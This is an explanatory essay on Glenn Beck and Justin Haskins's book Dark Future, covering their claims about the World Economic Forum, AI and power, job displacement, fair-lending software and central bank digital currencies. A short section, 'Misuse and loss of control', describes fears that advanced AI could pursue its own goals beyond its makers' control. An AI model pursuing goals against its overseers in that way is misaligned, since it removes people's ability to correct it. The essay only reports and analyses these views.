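# Glenn Beck and Justin Haskins's Dark Future on AI, digital surveillance and control

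## What is Dark Future, and what does it argue?

*Dark Future: Uncovering the Great Reset's Terrifying Next Phase* is a 2023 book by the American conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. Beck and Haskins argue that leaders in government, finance and business intend to use artificial intelligence, digital money, automation and other new technologies to take control of Western economies and societies. They mainly criticise the World Economic Forum (WEF), which holds the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders.

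Beck is a radio and television host and the founder of TheBlaze, a conservative media outlet. Haskins directs Heartland's Socialism Research Center, according to the bookseller Schweitzer. The publisher also credits a contributor, Donald Kendal, who works at the same centre and did research for three of Beck's books, according to another bookseller, Betty's Books. One of the three, *The Great Reset* (January 2022), was the direct predecessor of *Dark Future*. In it, Beck and Haskins described a movement among the powerful to remake the world economy through banks, government programmes and ratings of corporate conduct. *Dark Future*, published in July 2023, added technology to that account. Beck later turned to the news media in *Propaganda Wars*, the subject of The Federalist's *Saving America From The Propaganda Industrial Complex* (2024).

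Much of the argument in *Dark Future* is a hostile reading of documents the World Economic Forum published, and it is hard to follow without knowing what they contain.

### What the World Economic Forum proposed

Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum (WEF), and the then Prince of Wales announced the Great Reset on 3 June 2020, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic. The WEF's press release, *The Great Reset* (2020), called for "a new social contract" centred on human dignity and social justice, and for a summit on the theme the following January, which the pandemic prevented. Schwab (2020), in *Now is the time for a 'great reset'*, set out the plan in three parts. First, governments would steer markets toward fairer outcomes, for instance by changing wealth taxes and ending fossil-fuel subsidies. Second, stimulus money and private and pension investment would go toward shared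 goals such as equality and sustainability, and companies would have incentives to improve their environmental, social and governance record. Third, governments and business would use the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" for the public good, above all in health.

Schwab has promoted the idea of a Fourth Industrial Revolution since 2015. In his account, steam mechanised production in the first revolution, electricity made mass production possible in the second, and electronics automated production in the third. The fourth is the merging of physical, digital and biological technologies, such as AI, robotics, biotechnology and quantum computing. The term describes a trend, though Schwab has firm views on how to steer it.

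In the 2020 article, he wrote that every country had to take part and that every industry, "from oil and gas to tech, must be transformed". He said this would need stronger and more effective governments, but denied any ideological push for bigger ones.

The Great Narrative came a year later. Modern Diplomacy's *Leading Thinkers to Meet in Dubai for Great Narrative Meeting* (2021) reported that the WEF and the government of the United Arab Emirates would bring futurists, scientists and philosophers together that November to "co-create a narrative" for a more resilient, inclusive and sustainable future. Schwab and the economist Thierry Malleret then wrote a book from the meeting and from interviews with 50 thinkers. In its opening pages, available online as Monthly Barometer's *The Great Narrative*, they describe the book as a "call to action" but also as "a framework for future action, not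 a prescription". They write that nobody can predict the future, but that people can "imagine it and even design it". They also ask how to make new policy ideas "palatable so that a large majority of citizens embrace them", a passage that suspicious readers are likely to notice.

### How Beck and Haskins read it

Haskins summarised the book's thesis shortly before publication in an interview with Roth for TheBlaze, *The next phase of the Great Reset may bring a 'Dark Future'*. He said the Great Narrative, like the Great Reset, is a campaign to transform the global economy and rewrite the social contract in Western nations, but with a new focus on technology. According to Haskins, its backers plan to design AI, the metaverse, virtual reality, bioengineering and central bank digital currencies (digital money that a central bank issues directly) so that social scoring is one of their main purposes.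 He argued that building the backers' preferred values into these products makes it much easier to control people and centralise the ownership of property.

As Beck and Haskins say, Schwab did call for a new social contract, want incentives for corporate virtue, and write of designing the future. The two sides disagree about who would end up with power and whether the public would have any say. Schwab and Malleret present their ideas as proposals to voters and policymakers, while Beck and Haskins see a small class of people settling matters that belong to citizens and their legislatures. A Goodreads reviewer of *Dark Future* (2023) quotes page 32, where Beck asks whether anyone wants "nameless, faceless, unaccountable, unelected bureaucrats" to dictate how companies do business. The same disagreement shapes their views of the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Schwab's examples of it were diagnostics,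 vaccines and telemedicine, while Beck and Haskins see a period of upheaval that the people at the top intend to exploit.

ESG, short for environmental, social and governance, connects the first book to the second. Investors and rating firms use ESG measures to assess things that a company's ordinary accounts leave out, such as its carbon emissions, its treatment of workers or the make-up of its board. These ratings can attract investment or drive it away. Beck and Haskins liken this to social credit, the practice of scoring people or firms on their conduct and tying the score to access or penalties. Companies have to meet a standard that no legislature passed, and they are penalised through the capital markets if they don't. Haskins described to Roth how the world's largest shareholders tell a company's managers to cooperate or lose their jobs. The effects then reach ordinary people through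 the companies. Another Goodreads reviewer's summary of the book mentions the products on sale, the price of petrol and what people may say online.

The comparison is partly sound, since both systems attach consequences to a score. But ESG ratings are produced by competing private firms, cover companies rather than citizens, and can be ignored by investors. Haskins tried to answer part of this objection in a 2022 Heartland paper, a source for the book's last chapter, on whether financial institutions were using ESG scores to coerce individuals and small businesses. Some of the book's own references also suggest that the ESG system was less solid than the comparison implies. The streamer Angry Conservative read the book aloud in a Rumble playlist titled *Dark Future* and posted its endnotes. The sources listed for chapter 1 include an article from MIT's business school on ambiguity in ESG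 ratings and a December 2022 Reuters report that ESG funds were heading for their first annual outflow in a decade.

### The argument through the ten chapters

The library record for *Dark Future* (Forefront Books, 2023) lists ten chapter titles and about 80 pages of notes. The endnotes, one published excerpt and readers' accounts show how the argument develops, though for some chapters only in outline.

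Chapter 1 begins with President Eisenhower's 1961 farewell address about the military-industrial complex and revisits the Great Reset. Chapter 2 covers the Great Narrative, relying on Schwab and Malleret's book and a public conversation in Dubai between Schwab and an Emirati minister, Mohammad Al Gergawi.

The next two chapters cover "The Age of Disruption." The first, on automation, starts with the Luddites and moves through burger-flipping robots, self-driving vehicles and bank jobs to office work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Age of Disruption*, an excerpt from this chapter, is less gloomy than the book's title. In it, Beck grants that AI makes economies wealthier and raises the quality of life for most people, but he writes that it is also starting to push workers out of their jobs and that the trend will speed up over the next decade. Citing the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose,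 he adds that white-collar workers may be more exposed than blue-collar ones. He also includes three paragraphs that ChatGPT, then only months old, wrote about itself in his style, and tells the reader only afterward that they are ChatGPT's work with a few edits. Haskins said that technology could "displace, but not necessarily eliminate" hundreds of millions of jobs worldwide over a couple of decades.

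Chapter 4 covers virtual reality, cryptocurrency, quantum computers and the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds in which people would work, shop and meet. The metaverse section is a fair example of how Beck and Haskins build a case. They cite Facebook's change of name to Meta and the $10 billion it spent on the project in 2021, then Meta's partnership with the WEF, its ESG reporting, its statements on diversity, and a WEF initiative on "defining and building" the metaverse. The reader is meant to conclude that the WEF's values will end up in the product. They might, but a partnership and ESG reporting show whom Meta associates with, and are weak evidence of how its software will treat users.

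The title of chapter 5, "In The Future, You Will Own Nothing", plays on a line from a WEF video of predictions for 2030. *Is the Future Really That Dark?*, a review from the Capital Research Center, a conservative research group, describes the chapter's two main examples. The first is housing, where big investment firms have been buying up homes, though Beck concedes that the American home-ownership rate is still within its normal range by Federal Reserve figures. The second is the private car, which Beck and Haskins expect to disappear under the combined pressure of ESG investing, regulation, and companies like Uber and Lyft.

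Chapter 6, on a "new blueprint" for society, discusses AI more fully. Beck and Haskins fear that whoever chooses an AI system's values will shape the decisions that people come to leave to it. Chapter 7 turns to the human body. The "second wave of human evolution" in its title refers to human enhancement, and readers mention brain implants and gene editing. The endnotes in Rumble's *Chapter 7* begin with the same Dubai conversation as before. Haskins told Roth that some people in Davos had discussed using access to bioengineering to reduce wealth inequality, an idea he called insane. In its summary of *Dark Future*, the publisher makes the still broader charge that the elites plan to influence how people understand free will and what it means to be human.

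The WEF cannot pass laws or levy taxes, so none of this gets very far in the United States without the American government. Chapter 8, "Joe Biden and the Fundamental Transformation of the West", assigns that role to Biden's government, as the subtitle of the earlier book had already done. There were real connections between his government and the WEF. John Kerry took part in a WEF discussion of the post-pandemic social contract in June 2020, which Beck and Haskins cite in chapter 1, and Biden named him climate envoy that November.

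### Two kinds of fascism

Chapter 9 introduces a second opponent, the authoritarian states of Russia and China, which Beck and Haskins label "national fascism". They contrast it with the WEF's model, which they call "international fascism", meaning rule by experts, corporations and multilateral bodies across borders. "Fascism" is an odd word for the WEF's model, since most historians put nationalism at the centre of fascism. Beck and Haskins seem to be referring to the merging of corporate and state power. Haskins told Roth that big business is now so entangled with government and central banks that "you really cannot separate the two any longer".

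Beck and Haskins devote a chapter to Russia partly because Vladimir Putin and his admirers also attack Davos, and an American conservative might take them for allies. The Russian philosopher Alexander Dugin wrote a book against the Great Reset in 2021. The notes in *Chapter 9*, which Angry Conservative posted on Rumble, refer repeatedly to that book and also to a speech Putin gave in October 2021 at the Valdai Club, a Russian discussion forum. Beck and Haskins want readers to see that an enemy of the WEF can also be an enemy of liberty. Capital Research Center's reviewer welcomed that warning, despite disliking much else in *Dark Future*.

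According to one Goodreads reviewer, Beck holds that Putin invaded Ukraine partly to defeat the Great Reset, which threatened the fossil fuels on which Russia's economy depends. That is a bold reading, since Putin justified the war mainly by talking about NATO and questioning Ukraine's right to exist. Beck is also worried by the Western response. More than a thousand companies boycotted Russia alongside the official sanctions, and he asks what the same alliance of governments, banks and businesses could do to people at home.

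The objection to both systems is that a small class of people, whether in Moscow or Davos, would direct everyone else's lives. Haskins described this to Roth as a struggle thousands of years old over whether individuals should chart their own course or "qualified" people should do it for them.

### Motives and remedies

Roth also asked Haskins what the elites want and how much of it is intentional. Haskins said their motives vary. Some just want to make as much money as possible. Others have a saviour complex and believe that only a ruling class can keep the West competitive with China, so fear of one kind of "fascism" encourages the other. Many in corporations are afraid of their largest shareholders, and some people want as much power as they can get. In his account, they all understand that power, money and decision-making have to be centralised for everyone involved to get what they want.

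A common understanding among executives and officials is more believable than a secret committee, but it is harder to test because almost any motive they might have would fit it. Dark Future's case depends mainly on that common understanding.

The last chapter, "A Greater Narrative", is about what to do. One Goodreads reviewer mentions six principles to help ordinary Americans stand up to the elites, but their wording does not seem to be available outside the printed book. The endnotes do show the topics. Those in Rumble's *Chapter 10* cover Florida's measures against ESG in state pension investments, the Fair Access to Banking Act, a bill to stop banks from turning away lawful customers, and *Marsh v. Alabama*, the 1946 case in which the Supreme Court held that a company that owned a whole town could not ban religious leafleting on its streets. Presumably Beck and Haskins want to apply the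 same reasoning to large technology companies. The final batch, in Rumble's *Chapter 10*, part 3, has sources on data privacy and Senator Rand Paul's proposal to audit the Federal Reserve, followed by the Puritan John Winthrop, the Declaration of Independence and Emma Lazarus's poem for the Statue of Liberty. According to one reader, Beck takes the poem as a welcome to people who want to join the American project, and he closes by asking his readers to keep the country a "shining city on a hill".

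Several of these remedies would have government tell private companies whom to serve and what to consider when they invest, an unexpected position for a free-market think tank. Haskins addressed this when Roth asked him for the single most important step. He said conservatives need to rethink the role, rights and responsibilities of large corporations and financial institutions. Conservatives had spent too long empowering these firms in the name of free markets, he argued, while the firms collected subsidies, bailouts and legal protections and then turned on people and industries they disliked.

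Haskins accepted more of Schwab's premise about technology than he perhaps intended. He told Roth that the technology of the future "does need to be designed", but in a way that strengthens individual rights and the position of families, without saying who would design it.

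## How does the book say artificial intelligence could concentrate power?

Beck and Haskins fear that the designers of artificial intelligence will shape the decisions people leave to it, and this fear doesn't depend on AI being superhuman. In the published excerpt, Beck borrows three categories of AI from a Forbes article by Archil Cheishvili, the head of an AI company. Narrow AI performs specific tasks, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and superintelligence would far exceed them. Beck writes that the last two did not yet exist, "and boy am I glad about that", because he thinks the world isn't ready for them.

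Beck describes narrow AI as already everywhere. It picks the posts people see on social media, plans their driving routes, recommends films and catches fraud on their bank cards. He cites McKinsey's finding that companies quick to use AI in their supply chains improved their logistics costs by 15 percent and their inventory levels by 35 percent compared with slower rivals. Beck treats all this as a gain, apart from an aside about Google mixing "ideological bias" into the news it recommends. The aside introduces his later argument that people keep using the software because it is useful, while somebody else has decided what it will show them.

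Beck's definition of narrow AI did not fit ChatGPT well even in 2023. He quotes another Forbes contributor, Naveen Joshi, who wrote that narrow AI systems "can do nothing more than what they are programmed to do". Yet ChatGPT, which nobody had programmed to imitate a radio host, wrote paragraphs in Beck's style that he says were good enough to fool his editors. The three-part scheme has no category for a system that can do a wide range of tasks without matching people at all of them, and the most important AI of 2026 is of that kind.

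### The evidence on jobs

Beck takes most of his evidence on skilled work from Kevin Roose's book *Futureproof*. The examples date from 2018. A Chinese company's algorithm beat fifteen doctors at diagnosing brain cancer, and an American company's looked for tumours on CT scans with a twentieth of a radiologist's error rate. Twenty corporate lawyers also competed against software from the start-up LawGeex to find legal issues in five non-disclosure agreements. Roose wrote that the algorithm "crushed" the lawyers, with 94 percent accuracy against their average of 85.

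The figures are right, but "crushed" is too strong. LawGeex was testing its own product. According to Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex Hits 94% Accuracy in NDA Review vs 85% for Human Lawyers* (2018), each lawyer had up to four hours, and a consultant marked the answers on precision (P), the share of a participant's answers that were correct, and recall (R), the share of all the real issues that the participant found. The "accuracy" score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), so someone who found every issue but was wrong half the time would score only 67 percent. The World Economic Forum's *This AI outperformed 20 corporate lawyers at legal work* (2018) reports that in the same test, the best lawyer tied with the software at 94 percent and the worst scored 67.

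The software's clearest advantage was speed. It took 26 seconds, while the lawyers took 92 minutes on average. But its task was fairly crude. Adams pointed out in *Automated Review of Contracts* that the issues were very broad, such as whether an agreement had a clause against soliciting the other side's employees. A lawyer also has to work out what the clause covers and whether the client should accept it. Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, now works for a rival of LawGeex, but LawGeex itself warned that lawyers could not yet use the technology "as a standalone tool", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *AI software is more accurate, faster than attorneys when assessing NDAs*.

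Later tests come closer to measuring whether AI can replace a worker. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly as paid freelance work, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers gave the same instructions and files to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its newest public model scored 41.3 percent.

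Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require dealing with other people, so the score provides little evidence about jobs that mostly involve such work. Still, the jump supports Beck's claim that skilled office work was exposed.

Employment has changed much more slowly. Customer service, which ChatGPT had suggested in its paragraphs for Beck, is one area where it has begun to decline. Revelio Labs, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), found that the world's call centres employed 5.3 percent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Headcount had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no such falls from 2009 until then. The timing fits the spread of chatbots but doesn't prove that they caused the decline. Middle-income countries provide stronger evidence, because call-centre employment there used to move with other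 office work, but after ChatGPT's release it stalled or fell while the other work kept growing.

Half of the workers in those countries who change jobs move to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. This is close to Haskins's prediction that technology would displace jobs without necessarily eliminating them. However, the Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reported that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and does much besides answering calls, was still growing in November 2026.

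### From useful software to control

Beck and Haskins's argument about power is separate from their argument about jobs, because someone can lose a job to AI without anyone gaining power over them. Haskins gave the main steps of the argument about power in interviews about the book.

The argument starts with dependence on connected technology. In Blaze Media's *Are the elites trying to replace God with AI?*, Haskins said that the more people depend on it, "the easier it is to control and manipulate people's behavior". His host, Allie Beth Stuckey, brought up Brandon Jackson. Amazon cut him off from his smart-home devices for a week after a delivery driver falsely accused him of using a racial slur. Haskins added that some governments use AI to advise judges on sentencing. Some American courts do use statistical risk scores in this way. The maker of one, COMPAS, kept its formula secret, but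 in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the score as long as it did not determine the sentence.

The next step is design, where developers have to give a system a goal and also choose its training data and the limits on what it will do. Haskins told Roth that elites who control how these technologies develop could "literally change the course of human history".

The developers' choices then affect people who had no part in them. Software helps banks decide who gets a loan, platforms decide which posts people see, and employers decide who gets an interview. No legislature has voted on what these systems should aim for, and most of the people affected don't know.

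The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third depends on how many designers there are and whether they all want the same thing. An applicant treated badly by one bank's software can try a bank that uses a different system, so neither designer has much power over that person. The applicant loses that option if every bank buys from the same two suppliers, or if the same shareholders push all the banks toward the same goals. Beck and Haskins rely on the WEF and ESG investing to explain why the designers would all want the same thing, so their argument works only if those institutions have firm control over AI developers. Designers also have less power where the law can overrule them, as it often can in lending.

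### The lending example

Haskins's most concrete example is lending. He told Roth that he and Beck had found "substantial evidence" of developers building racial equity measures into AI so that it gives more "equitable" results than it would "without any imposed biases". He said many elites want ESG criteria in lending software so that certain racial groups can get credit at lower rates, but he did not name a bank or a program.

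Lending software usually estimates how likely an applicant is to repay from factors such as income, debts and payment history, and the lender approves people above some cut-off. A fairness constraint is an extra condition on the results. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 80 from group A and 60 from group B would repay. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those 140 people.

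A constraint called demographic parity requires equal approval rates. To meet it, the lender would have to turn away 20 good borrowers from group A, accept 20 people from group B who won't repay, or do some of each. This is roughly what Haskins fears. But a different constraint, equal opportunity, requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in either group, and the lender with perfect foresight already meets it. Real software makes mistakes, and equal opportunity matters when those mistakes reject good borrowers from one group more often than from the other. Some American lenders take an even milder approach, in which they train many models, find several that predict repayment about equally well, and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups.

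The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from treating applicants differently because of race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. A bank therefore can't simply program in a lower interest rate for one race, which is the most direct version of what Haskins describes. But Congress made an exception for special programmes that serve disadvantaged groups, and that exception is the best legal support for his worry. The act also requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse someone credit, even if software made the decision.

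No federal law requires equal approval rates. But for decades regulators applied a doctrine called disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking rule can be illegal if it harms one group more than others and the lender has no good business reason for it. Civil rights law therefore gave banks a reason to check their models for racial gaps well before ESG existed. In 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed dropping the doctrine from its credit rules.

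The idea of software "without any imposed biases" also has a problem. A model trained on a lender's past decisions will copy the judgement of its old loan officers, and a model designed for profit will approve different people from one designed for repayment. If designers' values matter as much as Haskins says, leaving out a fairness constraint is also a designer's choice.

### Misuse and loss of control

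In all these examples the AI does what its owners want. Many AI researchers have a different fear, that advanced AI will pursue its own goals and its makers won't be able to stop it. The two fears call for different precautions, which sometimes conflict. People worried about losing control want AI that reliably obeys its developers, but Beck and Haskins fear AI that obeys the wrong people. Spreading powerful AI among many owners would make it harder for a ruling class to form, but it would also create more chances for someone to lose control of a system.

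Beck had published on the second fear eleven years earlier. The last chapter of his 2012 book *Cowards* is about the "intelligence explosion", which would begin once AI became better than people at designing AI and could keep improving itself. The LessWrong forum post *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers* (2012) reproduces a long passage from it. In a sidebar Beck asks, "What if the machines don't want the same things we do?" He answers that every kind of AI people then knew how to build "definitely would not". His references include work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. It is hard to say how much of this was Beck's own thinking, since he had the help of 14 writers and seven contributors and researchers, according to The New American's *Glenn Beck’s “Cowards” is Uneven, Exasperating and Valuable*.

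Most of the chapter is optimistic. Beck looks forward to cures for cancer and enormous economic growth, and he writes, "The machines won't be the problem; humans will be." He means the bureaucrats and executives who he believes are holding technology back to protect their own positions. In *Dark Future* he still distrusts elites of this sort, but he says they are pushing technology forward.

Beck and Haskins have since also warned that people could lose control of AI. In Blaze Media's *The dark reality of how lawmakers are quietly using AI* (February 2026), Haskins said that elites at the latest Davos meeting wanted to give AI "a Davos core", and that superintelligence would follow soon after AGI and be "so powerful we can't really control it". These claims are in tension. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the people at Davos can't either, unless the values they build in early keep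 guiding it. Haskins may believe they would, but Beck had described making an AI's goals match people's as an unsolved research problem in *Cowards*.

Haskins also said that lawmakers had quietly told him they ask AI what to do about important decisions, though he gave no names or numbers. If so, the people who are supposed to check the dependence he warned of are themselves depending on AI.

Beck's view shifted in August 2026, after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said humanity was now "in the singularity". Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck’s URGENT warning* (2026) reports that Beck compared this to being pulled into a black hole, past the point of return. His advice still mostly concerned who controls the technology. He wanted to keep it out of China's control, and he told towns to bargain hard with companies that want to build data centres, for example by demanding an end to property tax.

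### Who holds the power in 2026

*Dark Future* presents the World Economic Forum, large investors and the Biden administration as the groups that would shape AI. In *How Biden and Big Tech Are Pushing A.I. to Go Woke*, a podcast episode promoting the book, Haskins warned that Biden and others on the left wanted the AI revolution to follow "their Davos values". Since Biden left office in January 2025, a few AI companies and the Trump administration have had far more influence over advanced AI than anyone at Davos.

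Beck partly adjusted to this in *Stargate's dark truth*, an article on the $500 billion data-centre project backed by OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and others. He wrote that the real winners would be "the companies that control the AI itself". He agreed with Trump that America should reach AGI before China, but warned against reckless speed. He still found a connection to Davos through an investment firm founded by the Emirati government.

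Trump's July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" begins from the same premise as Haskins's argument. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump warns that "ideological biases or social agendas" built into AI models can distort their output. Federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), a summary in a database of AI laws, notes exceptions for national security systems. Axios (2025) reported that the order also directs the government to be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private marketplace. At the signing, though, Trump encouraged all American companies to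 join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology".

Trump's order used government money to influence the values in AI without a new law from Congress. Beck and Haskins object to ESG because investors put similar pressure on companies, though readers of *Dark Future* might still welcome the order as a rescue. The order is much milder than anything in the book because it applies only to federal purchases. Its influence could still spread if developers would rather not build separate models for the government and everyone else.

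The administration went further in 2026, though it had taken office promising to leave the industry alone, as Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* noted that June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts the events. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June, Trump signed an order for a voluntary programme covering the most advanced models, with a clause saying it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, explains that the controls barred foreign nationals from using the models even inside the United States. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. OpenAI then limited the release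 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials approved a wider launch in July.

Critics with very different politics describe the result similarly. Conner (2026), of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner also notes that the government had still not published the framework in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Londoño, at the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "a licensing system in disguise", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the programme as involuntary in practice.

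Officials had a serious reason to act, because a model that is very good at hacking is dangerous whatever its political slant. Conner accepts that another administration might have done the same. He worries that officials could secretly demand political changes to a model as a condition of release, but he doesn't claim that they have.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is even closer to the book's argument. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reported that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence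 its own models was a security risk, which is very nearly Haskins's point about designers. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost.

The two sides of that dispute don't fit easily into the roles in *Dark Future*. Anthropic is an unelected company that tried to limit what an elected government could do with AI, and Beck and Haskins object to that kind of corporate power. Yet one of its limits was on mass surveillance, which they also fear. Haskins was warning about a Davos core in February 2026, the month the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic began, but the WEF had no visible part in that dispute or in the export controls. Beck and Haskins were right to expect a political struggle over who designs AI and what values go into it,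 but they were mostly wrong about who would be in it.

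## What do the authors fear from digital money and digital identity, and has it happened?

Beck and Haskins fear that a government could use a central bank digital currency (CBDC) to decide what each person may buy. Most American money is already digital, so the fear depends on how a CBDC would differ from an ordinary bank balance.

The main difference is that a bank balance is money a private bank owes its customer, while a CBDC would be money owed by the central bank. Michel (2023), in *Testimony Before the United States House of Representatives Committee on Financial Services*, called this a "radical departure" from the existing system. Michel, who works at the Cato Institute, wants Congress to ban CBDCs.

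| Form of money | Who owes it | Who keeps the record | Who can stop a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | The central bank | Nobody | Only the buyer or seller |
| Bank deposit | A private bank | The bank | The bank, sometimes on a government's orders |
| Bitcoin | Nobody | A worldwide network of computers, in public | No single company or government |
| CBDC | The central bank | The central bank, or firms working for it | Depends on the design |

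Michel described two kinds of central bank digital currency (CBDC) for the general public. In a direct CBDC, the central bank would keep everyone's accounts and process every payment. In an intermediated one, private firms would manage the accounts for the central bank but couldn't lend out the money as banks lend deposits.

### The refused petrol purchase

In *EXPLAINED*, a March 2023 broadcast with Haskins, Beck imagined a government telling everyone except essential employees to stay at home. "Your coin will not buy gas," he said, adding that the payment would be denied if a driver tried to fill up.

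Such a system would start with an account tied to a named person, with a note that the person isn't an essential employee. The issuer would add a rule that accounts with that note can't pay petrol stations. When the person tapped a card at a petrol station, the till would send the account number, the amount and the type of business to whoever runs the system. The software would find the rule and refuse the payment.

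None of this needs new technology. Americans already can't buy beer with their food stamp cards. Petrol would be easy to block because card networks label sellers by type of business. Fatty food, Beck's other example, would be harder. The software could block every payment to McDonald's, but at a supermarket the till would have to report each item.

Someone with food stamps can still buy beer with cash, though, and the driver could buy petrol the same way. To keep the driver at home, the government would need to know whose account it was, make sellers obey the rule, and leave the driver with no other usable money. Michel makes the last point about financial penalties in general, saying that people will avoid them if they have any way to do so. Beck saw this too, since he said the driver would have no way to pay "other than that card". His example therefore only works if a government gets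 rid of cash, bank cards and cryptocurrency, or makes them useless, which is a much bigger step than issuing a CBDC.

Beck also conceded that he was describing a possibility, saying of the fast-food ban, "There's not anything in the works to do this." Haskins was less cautious. He said the Biden administration had stated that a CBDC must account for climate change, equity and pollution, and concluded that the government would program it to prohibit some uses. The administration did list such goals in September 2022, but the environmental ones were about the energy and pollution involved in running the payment system, not what people bought.

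Beck went on to predict that a banking collapse would lead to very high inflation, perhaps hyperinflation, and that the Federal Reserve would offer a digital dollar as the cure. Several American banks failed that spring, but inflation fell over the following year and the Fed issued no digital currency.

### FedNow, the commercial code and who owns the money

In a broadcast shortly before they announced *Dark Future*, Beck and Haskins focused mainly on FedNow, a payment service that the Federal Reserve planned to launch that July. Haskins called it a "steppingstone" to a central bank digital currency (CBDC). He compared the Fed to a drug dealer who gives people a small taste first, and said FedNow would get people used to dealing with the Fed directly.

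FedNow lets one bank send money to another within seconds at any hour. The customers at each end still have ordinary bank deposits and don't deal with the Fed directly. Cercone (2023), in *Here's why social media panic over digital currency is overblown*, explained for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that FedNow was separate from the Fed's research on a central bank digital currency (CBDC). FedNow was optional for banks and customers and did not replace cash. A CBDC would need action by Congress.

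FedNow arguably made a CBDC less likely. Supporters of a CBDC had promised faster payments, and Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor, said in August 2022 that she expected FedNow to address the problems that some people wanted a CBDC to solve. Beck had heard that FedNow was an alternative to a CBDC but didn't believe it. More than three years after FedNow launched, the United States has no CBDC.

The broadcast's second claim was about the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales, loans and other business dealings that each state adopts for itself. In 2022, the Uniform Law Commission and the American Law Institute had proposed amendments on digital assets. Beck told listeners that the new definition of money included CBDCs. Haskins then said that the amendments didn't use the term "CBDC" and wouldn't create one, but that they laid the foundation for a programmable and trackable CBDC.

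He was partly right. The amendments define money as a medium of exchange that a government has authorised or adopted, but exclude any that was already in use before a government adopted it. Bitcoin, which El Salvador made legal tender in 2021, is therefore excluded, but a new government digital currency could qualify. The amendments also set out how lenders can secure a claim on electronic money that a borrower offers as collateral. These rules were useful even without a digital dollar, because the Bahamas and a few other countries had already issued CBDCs. The amendments don't give the Fed power to issue a CBDC or require digital money to be programmable or trackable.

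The argument still affected state politics. South Dakota's governor, Kristi Noem, vetoed the amendments that March, and Florida passed a law against CBDCs in May. The Florida law removes CBDCs from the definition of money in the state's commercial code, which makes them less convenient in business but can't stop the Fed from issuing one. Keatinge and Koeckler overstate the law's reach in *Down the Rabbit Hole*, a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, when they write that it prohibits the use of CBDCs in the state.

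Haskins's most alarming claim was that people would not own any of their money under a central bank digital currency (CBDC). He said that under the commercial code, cash that someone deposits becomes the bank's property. Nobody could withdraw a CBDC as physical cash, he argued, so it would always belong to whoever ran the account.

Beck described deposits correctly. Under standard banking law, a customer exchanges cash for a claim on the bank. But he exaggerated the danger when he said that depositors are last in line if the bank fails. Federal insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and depositors are repaid before the bank's other ordinary creditors.

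But Haskins's conclusion about CBDCs doesn't follow. A bank takes ownership of deposits because it is borrowing them, mostly to lend out again. A firm managing CBDC accounts would have no such right, and the holder would have a claim on the Fed, much like someone with a banknote. In that respect, a CBDC would be safer than a bank balance. But legal ownership does little to help someone whose payments don't go through, and the better arguments against CBDCs are about surveillance and control.

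### The privacy argument

In testimony to Congress, Michel described a scenario very close to Beck's. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, he said, a government could have programmed a CBDC to pay only "essential" businesses, or to alert the authorities when someone spent money on travel. He also worried about ordinary record-keeping. American officials already need no warrant to get much of the financial data that banks hold, but they have to approach each bank separately. Michel admits that this protection is marginal, but says a CBDC would remove it, because all the data would be "only a keystroke away" and AI would make it easier to search.

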